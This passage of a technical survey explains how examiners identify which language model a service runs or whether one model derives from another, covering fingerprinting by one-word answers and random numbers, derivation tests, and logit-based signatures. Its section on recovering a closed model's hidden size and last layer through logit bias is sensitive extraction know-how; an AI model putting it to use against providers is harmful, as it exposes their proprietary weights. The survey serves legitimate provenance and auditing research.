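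3. The examiner cuts the service's reply at three points and asks each candidate to continue from there. The continuations are compared with what the service wrote next, and the two best matches count.
4. The helper writes a follow-up question based on the service's reply. The service and the candidates all answer it after reading the same conversation.
5. The examiner adds up the similarity scores for each candidate. Half of each score measures similarity of meaning, and half measures how many short word sequences the texts share.

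The continuation step relies on a model assigning its own text a higher probability than other models do. Li and colleagues tested this with four models and found that it generally held for each model's replies. A long passage of the service's own text may also influence the continuation more than a hidden system prompt that the candidates don't have.

AdaptPrint identified the right model among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases when it used three starting questions. With one starting question, accuracy ranged from 56% to 66%, depending on the question. Comparing direct replies alone gave 61.6%, and adding the continuations and follow-up questions raised accuracy to 80.6%. The method often failed to recognize one model, MiMo-V2.5, whose replies as a candidate were much longer than the service's. A similarity measure that ignored the extra length fixed most of these failures but lowered accuracy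 over all models to 32.4%.

### Random numbers and one-word answers

Much shorter replies can also identify a model if there are enough of them. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) tested 165 models on ten simple tasks, such as naming a random color or a number between 1 and 100, in each of four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts 30 times. When asked for a number in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and GPT-4o varied among 42, 37 and 57. Across all models and prompts, the most common answer typically made up 71% of the replies.

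Bruckner compares two models' answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the shares of each model's replies that go to each answer, and H is entropy in bits. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. Suppose one model always says 42, while another says 42 half the time and 47 the other half. Their average is 75% for 42 and 25% for 47, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The models' own entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

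Averaged over the 40 prompts, the typical divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models. The first figure isn't zero because each half contains only about 15 answers per prompt. Bruckner then tested claims that a set of answers came from a particular model. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight prompts, or about 120 queries, both error rates rose to 10.6%. A customer who checked 100 honest services at these thresholds would wrongly suspect about seven to eleven of them.

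This tests a claimed identity, which is easier than picking the exact model from a long list. Bruckner guessed each model's family from its nearest neighbor and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, but didn't try to pick the exact model.

### Forty one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, October 2026) used one-word answers to pick the exact model from 94 candidates. The 96 questions include "Name a smell" and "Name a villain". Each model answered every question eight times. Parikh built each model's profile from six of the answers and tested the method on the other two, rotating which two were held out.

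The score of model m is a sum over the answers received:

Σ log((n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V))

Here n is the number of times m gave the same answer in its profile, N is the number of answers m gave to the question, and V is the number of distinct answers from all models, plus one. The examiner picks the model with the highest score. Without the 0.1, a single unexpected answer could rule a model out, because the logarithm of zero would be minus infinity.

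Suppose a service answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. Model A gave this answer in 6 of its 8 profile replies, and model B never did. If V is 10, then:

- Model A scores ln(6.1 / 9) ≈ −0.39
- Model B scores ln(0.1 / 9) ≈ −4.50

The difference is ln(61), or about 4.1 nats (units of natural logarithm), so this one answer favors A by 61 to 1. A common answer is much weaker evidence. If A had answered "lavender" 7 times out of 8 and B 6 times out of 8, another "lavender" would favor A by only 0.15 nats.

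Adding the scores assumes that the answers are independent, but Parikh found that many of the questions provide similar information. A large total therefore shouldn't be converted into odds, even if the right model ranks first. The table gives the share of trials in which the right model ranked first.

| Number of questions | One answer each | Two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
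| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Random guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. With all 96 questions, the method only mistook models for others in the same family. The test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, but the method also identified models on a second host and, somewhat less often, models with a system prompt.

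On a subset of 66 questions, 40 answers identified the model 92% of the time with Parikh's score but only 65% with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence requires a good estimate of how often the service gives each answer, which one reply per question can't provide. Counting how often the service gave each model's most common answer was only 76% accurate, because it ignores rarer answers, such as "petrichor", that few other models give.

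Choosing the questions carefully also helped. Ten selected questions, asked twice each, identified 81% of models, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. But when Parikh repeated the selection on different samples of answers, only four of the ten questions were the same, so most of them are probably not special.

### Random digits and long sequences

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses random digits and strings instead of words. Its method, IRIS, turns each reply into 179 statistics, such as how often each symbol appears and how often it repeats. A classifier then estimates the probability that each known model wrote the reply, and IRIS adds the logarithms of each model's probabilities across all replies. When the examiner asked for eight random digits at a time, accuracy among 17 models rose from 68% with one reply to 98% with 32.

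Some requests are much more informative than others. Among six closely related Qwen3 models, asking for a string of digits distinguished pairs of models well after a single query, but asking for a single coin flip did not even after 48. If the host sets the temperature to zero, the model will normally give the same answer each time a question is repeated, so the examiner has to ask different questions.

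In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked each of 51 models for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in a single request, then trained a classifier on the replies. One part of the classifier uses 944 statistics about the sequence, and the other processes the numbers in order. The classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from one reply and 97.1% of the time from four. Accuracy with the statistics alone was 91.3%, so the second part added little, perhaps because some of the statistics already describe the order of the numbers.

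The two studies tested length in different ways, so their results may not conflict. Zhang and colleagues requested strings of different lengths and found no stable relationship between requested length and accuracy, but a model may behave differently when asked for a longer string. Meng and colleagues shortened replies that the models had already written, rather than requesting shorter sequences, and their classifier was right only 50.3% of the time when it saw just the first 32 integers. Zhang and colleagues also note that a longer reply to the same request can't contain less information, even if a particular classifier fails to use it.

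Meng and colleagues' classifier could be less accurate on a new service. They randomly split the replies to each prompt between training and testing, and did not control the system prompts, sampling settings or interfaces used to collect the replies. If most replies from one model came through a particular interface, the classifier could have learned the effects of that interface as well as those of the model.

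### Why models differ on trivial choices

A model's answers are stable because its weights and the prompt determine the probability of each possible next token. If the weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same, repeated replies are draws from nearly the same distribution. When Parikh retested 14 models weeks to three months later, the most common answer was unchanged on 89% of questions.

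It is less clear why the distributions differ between models. Bruckner suggests that the differences come from how each model divides text into tokens, how often words appear in its training data, how later training changed its preferences, and the software that runs it. This is conjecture, since Bruckner didn't test the causes separately. Doing so would require models that differ in only one of these respects, such as two models trained on the same data but with different tokens.

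Some of Bruckner's results fit the idea that both early and later training affect a model's answers. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, gave answers closest to those of DeepSeek models. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, derived from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. Bruckner attributes this to heavy later training, which is plausible but untested.

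It may also matter that these questions have no right answer. Training pushes all models toward the same answer to a factual question, but there is no comparable pressure for them to agree on a random number. This too is a conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Parikh found that models often favor the same answers even to questions like these.

### Style and knowledge

Longer replies also reveal a model's writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models wrote a reply, and it was right 97% of the time. The classifier relied largely on word choice. Much of the signal remained after another language model rewrote, translated or summarized the replies, so the models must also differ in the content of their replies.

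Such a classifier doesn't need special questions, so it can work on text that the examiner didn't request. But Bruckner points out that it needs long replies, and choosing among five models is much easier than choosing among 94. LLMmap's results also suggest that ordinary text contains plenty of evidence. When Pasquini and colleagues retrained its classifier on replies to everyday requests, such as summarizing a paragraph, it reached about 90% accuracy, though it needed more queries than with the crafted questions.

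A model's knowledge can also help identify it. *KBF* (May 2026), by Fang, Feng and colleagues, uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Facts that every model has learned, or that none has, can't be used to tell models apart, just as photographs that are easy or impossible for all classifiers can't. According to Zhang and colleagues, KBF's questions are specific to the model being tested, so an examiner with many candidates would need many sets of questions.

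### Query costs and unknown models

| Method | Candidates | Queries to the service | Right model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 42 | 8 | 95.3% |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 6 | 80.6% |
| IRIS | 17 | 32 | 98% |
| One-word answers | 94 | 40 | 92.5% |
| Integer sequence | 51 | 1 | 92.7% |
| Writing style | 5 | 1 | 97% |

The accuracies are not directly comparable because the tests differed. For instance, AdaptPrint's test included long, varied system prompts, while Parikh's main test had none. The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much output a method needs, since the single integer sequence is hundreds of tokens long, whereas 40 one-word answers may be shorter in total.

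Most of the work is in collecting replies from the candidates. LLMmap's training set contained 25,200 replies (42 models, 75 applications and eight questions), and Parikh's profiles required about 72,000, but an examiner can reuse both for later tests. AdaptPrint must query the candidates again for each new service. With three starting questions and 27 candidates, this takes 405 queries, plus six to the service itself. Li and colleagues put the total cost at only about $0.044 per service. Bruckner's fingerprints cost about $0.21 per model.

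All the accuracies in the table are for closed-set identification. If a model is missing from its list, Parikh's method assigns it to the nearest relative, and neither Parikh nor Meng and colleagues tested whether their methods could detect that a model was missing. Open-set accuracy has usually been lower where researchers have tested it. Parikh reports that FLIPS, which uses random two-symbol sequences, identified 96% of 237 model configurations in the closed-set case and 90% in the open-set case.

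LLMmap's open-set version correctly identified models used in its training 91% of the time and models added later 81% of the time. To recognize models with no stored vector, Pasquini and colleagues trained a second classifier on the distances between the service's vector and all the stored ones. A simple limit on the distance to the nearest stored vector hadn't worked because typical distances varied between models. The second classifier was right 82% of the time on a test in which half the cases were unknown models. If only one service in ten ran an unknown model, and the classifier did equally well on known and unknown ones, about two-thirds of its "unknown" answers would be wrong. AdaptPrint instead answers "none of these" when the top two candidates have similar scores. Requiring a larger gap between the scores rejects more unknown models, but also more correct identifications.

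Showing that a service isn't running the model it claims is easier than identifying an unknown model, because the examiner can compare the service's replies with those of the claimed model. Zhang and colleagues simulated services that sent 30% of their requests to a different model. With 80 queries, IRIS detected 85% of these cases when it had a profile of the substitute and 78% when it didn't. The 85% figure excludes about a fifth of the model pairs, which IRIS couldn't reliably tell apart.

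## Testing whether one language model was derived from another

Fine-tuning changes a model's answers, so an examiner may not be able to identify a derivative's parent by matching their profiles. To test for derivation, the examiner instead checks whether the suspect resembles the supposed parent more than it resembles unrelated models. No fixed level of resemblance can show derivation, because some separately trained models are much more alike than others. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, pairs of separately trained small models chose the same next token on 33% of prompts on average, but one such pair, GPT-2 Large and Megatron-GPT2-345M, agreed on 64%.

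### One test for each control model

Nikolić and colleagues compare models by how often they choose the same next token, which requires neither the source's weights nor optimized prompts like those of ProFLingo and LLMPrint. Their prompts are random unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". For each control model, they test whether the suspect agrees with the source significantly more often than with that control, and they report a derivation only if the source beats every control. Each comparison is a z-test, which divides the gap between two rates by its standard error:

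z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the suspect's rates of agreement with the source and the control, p is their average, and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the nearest control on 45%. Then p is 0.535, the standard error is 0.0223, and z is 0.17 / 0.0223, or about 7.6. If the true rates were equal, the chance of a lead at least this large would be about 1 in 80 trillion.

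Running many tests makes at least one false positive more likely, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. The nearest control usually determines the result because it normally has the largest p-value. For rates near 50%, getting that p-value below 0.05 takes a lead of about 3.7 percentage points with 1,000 prompts and 2.1 points with 3,000. Adding prompts can therefore lower precision, because a lead of two or three points could easily come from similar training data.

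### Accuracy and query cost

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One contains ten general-purpose models and 100 derivatives. The other is more varied, with 57 smaller pre-trained models and 383 derivatives, but its family trees are less certain because the researchers inferred some of them from names, descriptions and similar weights. Without a suspected parent to start from, the tester picked the pre-trained model most similar to the model being tested and compared it with all the others. In the table, recall is the share of true derivations that the tester found.

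| Prompts | General-purpose: precision | General-purpose: recall | Varied: precision | Varied: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% and 82%. The true parent was the most similar model for only 93% and 89% of the derivatives, so more prompts could not have raised recall much.

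Precision rose to nearly 100% when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance. But the wrong parents in that test were chosen at random, so they were rarely the suspect's nearest neighbor. Real accusers usually suspect a model because it already resembles theirs, so their false positive rate could be much higher.

The examiner can send the suspect fewer prompts by choosing them more carefully. When Nikolić and colleagues picked each prompt from 64 candidates, favoring those on which the known models disagreed, 500 prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. However, the source and every control must answer all 32,000 candidates. The chosen prompts are also not a random sample, so the error guarantee of the z-tests no longer holds.

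### Controls that are too close

Controls that are too unlike the suspect cause false accusations, but controls related to the source make the test miss real derivations. Suppose a startup fine-tunes a company's chat model, and the tester uses the chat model's base model as a control. If the startup's model agrees with the chat model on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the base model on 60%, z is only 0.9. The tester would report no derivation, even though the startup's model descends from both. To avoid this error, the tester has to know which models are unrelated to the source, and developers don't always disclose which model they started from.

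### Returning a set of possible parents

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, avoid making a parent and grandparent compete by returning a set of models instead of a single winner:

1. Calculate each candidate's distance from the suspect, such as the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ.
2. Find the candidate whose distance is furthest below the pool's average, relative to how much it varies between prompts.
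3. Shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how often some candidate stands out as much by chance.
4. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, move the candidate from the pool to the set and repeat the test on the rest. Otherwise, stop.

The set stays empty if no candidate stands out. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models. When a pool of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

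The set also has a proven coverage guarantee. As the number of prompts grows without limit, the probability that the set contains every true source is at least 1 − α, or 95% for α = 0.05. The guarantee requires that the prompts be independent and that the difference between two equally close candidates' distances vary from prompt to prompt.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the proof defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect. An unrelated model counts as a true source if it is the closest, and a grandparent doesn't count if it is farther away than the parent. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the 96%, which is an experimental result.

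The significance level α limits how often the test adds a model when all the candidates are equally close, but not how often it stops too soon and leaves out a true parent. Avoiding the second error requires enough prompts, and results leveled off only at between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on the number of ancestors.

Another difficulty is that unrelated candidates are rarely equally close to the suspect. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, enough to make a difference of one percentage point highly significant, so one would expect the procedure to add many unrelated models to the set. It is unclear why the reported sets stayed so small.

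### LeaFBench

A deployed service may not return the most probable next token for a bare prompt. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances, to include more realistic conditions. It starts from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters and adds public derivatives made by fine-tuning, quantization, merging and distillation. Other instances keep a model's weights but change its system prompt or sampling settings, add retrieved documents, rewrite the incoming query or add noise to the logits. The benchmark compares each of 13 source models with all 149 instances, giving 1,937 pairs.

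The table shows how black-box methods rank, using results from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao and colleagues) and *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Each method could send a model at most 200 queries.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derivatives detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SetPrint | Changes in replies | 0.78 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Changes in replies | 0.72 | 37% |
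| TRAP | Replies to optimized prompts | 0.71 | 23% |
| Model Equality Testing | Distributions of replies | 0.66 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Replies to crafted questions | 0.63 | 25% |
| Sentence embeddings | Average meaning of replies | 0.58 | 28% |

The ranking depends on the measure. TRAP ranks third by AUC but last by detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, which matters more for an accusation. LLM DNA, which trains a classifier on known pairs, had a higher AUC than any method in the table (0.81) but detected only 29% of derivatives at that false positive rate.

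By comparison, *SELF* (2025) reports that its method, which reads the weights, detected 98% of derivatives at the same false positive rate on 65 models from the benchmark's seven families. The method's main failure was on a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

These scores don't show how a test with control models would perform. LeaFBench applies a single threshold to all pairs when evaluating each method, so a heavily fine-tuned derivative and its source can score lower than two unrelated strong models. Nikolić and colleagues' method compares each suspect with its own controls, which could correct for this, but neither Shao and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested it on LeaFBench.

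### Comparing how replies change

The two best methods in the table make small changes to a prompt and measure how the reply changes. If a system prompt shifts all of a model's replies in the same direction, subtracting one reply from another may cancel part of the shift.

ZeroPrint, introduced by Shao and colleagues in October 2025, works as follows:

1. Take two code snippets for the model to complete, and make four variants of each by replacing random words with words of similar meaning.
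2. Send all ten prompts 20 times each, turn the prompts and replies into vectors with an embedding model, and average the vectors of repeated replies.
3. For each variant, calculate how far the prompt's vector moved from the original, Δx, and how far the reply's vector moved, Δy.
4. For each snippet, find a matrix J for which Δy ≈ JΔx, and average the two matrices.
5. Calculate the correlation between the source's matrix and the suspect's.

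The matrix estimates the Jacobian, which describes how each part of the output responds to each part of the input. The estimate is very rough because each vector has 768 numbers, which gives the Jacobian 589,824 entries, while the four variants of a snippet supply only 3,072 numbers about the replies. Many matrices fit equally well, and the method favors one with small entries. Both models receive the same prompts, so their matrices can differ only because their replies changed differently. ZeroPrint is therefore mostly an indirect way of comparing those changes.

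Shao and colleagues justify the method with a proof about a single artificial neuron, whose output is f(WX + K) for input X. Under certain approximations, the derivative of the output with respect to X carries more than four times as much information about the weight W as the output does. But ZeroPrint has to estimate the derivative from the model's replies, and the estimate can't contain more information than the replies do, so any advantage must come from discarding information that has little to do with the model's origin.

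The method needs repeated replies to average out random sampling. With only one reply per prompt, its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.61. Increasing the number of variants per snippet from 4 to 14 raised the AUC to 0.78 but required 600 queries. When Han and colleagues reran ZeroPrint with 200 queries, they got the same AUC but detected only 32% of derivatives at a 1% false positive rate, about the same as Model Equality Testing.

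SetPrint compares the changes directly. Han and colleagues use four code snippets and make four variants of each by swapping neighboring letters in five words. They scale each change in the reply to the same length and calculate:

τ = (1/16) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄)

Here rᵢ is the change in the source's reply to variant i, sᵢ is the change in the suspect's reply, and r̄ and s̄ are their averages. The dot product is large when the two changes point in similar directions. Subtracting the averages removes each model's general reaction to typos. This raised the share of derivatives detected from 33% to 40%.

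The exact typo mattered less than the snippet. When Han and colleagues compared changes caused by different typos in the same snippet, the AUC fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. When they also mixed up the snippets, it fell to 0.49, no better than guessing.

### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B

The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base model for it. When Parikh compared 94 models' one-word answers, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. On average, each of Palmyra's answers favored Qwen3 over the next candidate by 2.3 nats, or about ten to one. Bruckner found that the two models' answers were as close to each other as two halves of a typical model's answers are.

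This is strong evidence that the two services answer alike, but it doesn't establish descent, since a shared ancestor, similar training data or training on the other model's replies could have the same effect. Hidden instructions may also have influenced the answers. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, billed 243 input tokens for a one-line question to Palmyra X5, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Even if two models are each other's nearest neighbors, that doesn't show which came first, because the relationship is symmetric.

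Comparing weights would rule out some of these explanations. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguishes models that inherited weights from models that learned to behave alike through distillation, but its method can't show which model came first either. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer the order from the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the data it trains on, and a child that starts from the resulting weights should inherit some of that gain. A parent would have no such gain on data used only to train the child.

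## Mathematical constraints on a language model's output probabilities

An examiner who can't see a suspect model's weights can sometimes check its last layer using the token probabilities the model outputs. This test is far more precise than methods that need only text, but it usually requires thousands of log-probabilities.

A language model first turns the text so far into a hidden vector h, a list of d numbers. Its last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

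ℓ = Wh

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. Olmo 3 8B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a d of 4,096. Whatever the prompt, its logits are a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of W, so they lie in the same 4,096-dimensional subspace. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck, after the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities. The standard softmax is still the most popular choice for transformers, according to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

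Services that reveal probabilities usually return log-probabilities instead of logits:

log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

The second term is the same for every token, so the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the gap between their logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that subtracting this term adds at most one dimension to the subspace. An examiner can remove the term by subtracting the average log-probability from each token's log-probability.

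### A model with three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens and d = 1, so h is a single number and W is a single column. The table compares two such models when h = 1.

| | W = (2, 1, 0) | W = (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | −0.17, −2.17, −3.17 |
| Gap between tokens 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Gap between tokens 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

Another prompt would change h, but both gaps would change in proportion, so the first gap is always twice the second for one model and three times the second for the other. A single output is therefore enough to tell the models apart, unless h is exactly zero, which would make all three tokens equally likely. The examiner doesn't need to know the prompt or any hidden instructions, because they change h but not W.

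The same reasoning gives much stronger evidence for a real model. Pythia 70M, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and d = 512. About 513 log-probabilities determine h and the constant, and the examiner can then use W to predict the other 49,791. An independently trained model has practically no chance of matching them all, so the examiner doesn't need reference models.

However, the test needs log-probabilities for more than d + 1 tokens. Otherwise, some value of h will normally fit whatever numbers the service returns. If d is 4,096, a list of the 20 most probable tokens provides no evidence about the subspace.

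### Building and checking the signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, showed how to use the subspace as a signature even when a service returns only a few log-probabilities at a time. Their method relies on logit bias, a setting that lets users add a number to the logits of chosen tokens. For a service that returns five log-probabilities, the steps are:

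1. Send a prompt and record the most probable token and its log-probability.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias on four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five.
3. Compare each of the four with the original top token, and subtract the bias.
4. Repeat until every token in the vocabulary has a log-probability.
5. Do the same for d different prompts. The d outputs normally define the whole subspace.

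Suppose the top token's log-probability is −1, and adding a bias of 20 to the token "helix" puts it 9 above the top token. Without the bias, "helix" would be 11 below the top token, so its log-probability is −12.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost for a service with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and d = 4,096:

| What the service returns | Calls per full output | Price of the signature |
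|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities, the same each time | 25,000 | $512 |
| Five log-probabilities, varying among four versions | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Only the chosen token | 800,000 | $16,384 |

The second row matters because real services often return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests. If h changes between calls, their results can't be combined into one output. Finlayson and colleagues therefore leave a second token unbiased and use the gap between its log-probability and the top token's to identify which version of h produced each response.

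An examiner who has the source model's weights can skip most of this work. Because W is known, the examiner needs only one output from the suspect model, covering somewhat more than d tokens. With d = 4,096, testing 5,000 tokens four at a time would take about 1,250 calls if the service were consistent.

To check an output, the examiner measures the residual, which is the distance from the output to the closest point in the source's subspace. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia 70M against the subspaces of several checkpoints and similar models. Only the checkpoint that had produced the output gave a residual near zero, even when compared with the checkpoints just before and after it.

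### The hidden size of a closed model

The examiner can also use these outputs to find d, which many developers keep secret. The examiner collects more than d outputs and counts how many are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. In practice, rounding errors make every output slightly independent, so the examiner instead calculates the singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary in each direction, and counts those that come before a sudden drop in size.

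For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs and found that their singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, obtained the exact hidden dimensions of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed them. They published 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, but withheld the figures for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo at OpenAI's request. The guess of 4,096 for those models is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and babbage-002 shows that OpenAI didn't always choose a power of two.

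Hidden size is useful mainly for ruling models out. A service with d = 2,048 isn't running an unmodified model with d = 4,096, but finding d = 4,096 doesn't identify the model, because LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B both have that hidden size.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, because their attack could also recover the last layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested defenses such as removing logit bias and refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities. The second would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Such restrictions protect a developer's secrets but also make it harder for outsiders to check which model a service is running.

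### What happens when a model changes

The subspace depends only on W, so fine-tuning can change it only by changing W. Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, tested this on Google's Gemma using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to some of a model's weight matrices. They measured how far each suspect model's outputs were from Gemma's subspace and counted how many dimensions 300 outputs added to it.

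| Suspect | Average distance | Added dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.003 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on attention layers | 0.0001–0.004 | 1 |
| Gemma, LoRA on the last layer | 660,000–750,000 | 11–22 |
| Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

The single added dimension in the first two rows is the constant in the log-probabilities. Training the attention layers left the signature intact. Training the last layer moved the outputs as far from the subspace as Gemma-2's, a newer model, but the relationship was still detectable from the number of added dimensions. If LoRA adds a matrix of rank r to W, the new outputs can add at most r dimensions, however many outputs the examiner collects, but each of Gemma-2's 300 outputs added a new dimension.

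Yang and Wu tested only one source model and one other model, and they didn't test full fine-tuning of the last layer. Full fine-tuning can change W in every direction, in which case the dimension count would no longer distinguish a derivative from an independent model.

Finlayson and colleagues also propose using the signature to diagnose updates. If the log-probabilities change but stay in the same subspace, the host may have changed a hidden prompt or trained only the earlier layers. A small change in the subspace's dimensions suggests LoRA on the last layer, and an entirely new subspace suggests full fine-tuning or a different model.

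A match is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that two models share a last layer, but it doesn't show that all their weights are identical. The test is better suited to licensing disputes than to detecting quantization, because hosts generally leave the last layer at full precision. A failed match doesn't show that the models are independent, since briefly training the last layer is enough to cause a mismatch.

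### The ellipse signature

Anyone who knows a model's subspace can forge outputs that fit it. In the three-token example, a host could run the second model and adjust its log-probability for token 1 until the first gap was twice the second gap. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses another constraint that is much harder to forge.

Just before the last layer, most language models normalize the hidden vector to a fixed length, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W and the model's other output weights stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse.

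Suppose d = 2 and the normalized vector is (x, y), with x² + y² = 1. One model's logits for three tokens are (3x, y, 0), and another's are (2x, y, 0). Both models have the same subspace, so the earlier test can't separate them. Let a be the gap between tokens 1 and 3, and b the gap between tokens 2 and 3. The two models' outputs satisfy:

- First model: (a/3)² + b² = 1
- Second model: (a/2)² + b² = 1

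If x = 0.6 and y = 0.8, the first model produces a = 1.8 and b = 0.8. These values give 1 in the first equation but 1.45 in the second, so the second model couldn't have produced them.

For a real model, the examiner reverses the last layer's calculation and checks whether the resulting vector has the right length. Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. To make the test harder, they first altered each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

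To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker first has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown parameters, so the attacker needs about that many outputs, compared with only d for the subspace. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of collecting them in September 2025:

| Model | d | Outputs needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
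| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

A rich attacker could afford these prices, so the more serious obstacle is fitting the ellipse afterward. The time this takes grows as d⁶, so doubling d makes it take 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with d = 64. Extrapolating from tests with d up to 256, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. This is a very long extrapolation, and a better algorithm could shorten the time. They also haven't proved that a forger must recover the ellipse.

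The protection applies only to closed models, because anyone can calculate an open model's ellipse from its weights. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user complained about a harmful reply and the developer denied that its model had produced it, the third party could check the log-probabilities saved with the reply against the ellipse. A dishonest user could still combine genuine outputs from different prompts into a false reply, so the third party would also have to check that the outputs belonged together.

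The host's settings matter more for the ellipse than for the subspace. Changing the temperature rescales the logits, which keeps them in the same subspace but moves them off the ellipse. If the temperature stays constant, all the outputs are off the ellipse by the same factor, so the examiner can still recognize the pattern.

### Token rankings

A service could provide a signature without revealing any probabilities. The signature in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens from most to least probable.

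Apart from ties, W = (2, 1, 0) allows only two of the six orders: 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. W = (3, 1, 0) allows the same two, so rankings can't separate these two tiny models, but rankings become much more distinctive as the vocabulary grows. A random matrix with seven tokens and d = 3 allows 352 of 5,040 orders. With 32,000 tokens and d = 400, it allows roughly 10^2,609 out of 10^130,271, so a ranking from one model is extremely unlikely to be possible for another.

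The examiner tests a ranking by using linear programming, a standard optimization method, to search for an h from which the candidate W would produce that ranking. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings from a Pythia 70M checkpoint and tested them on other versions of the model. After a single training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could not produce any of the full rankings. Lowering the precision of the weights also destroyed the signature.

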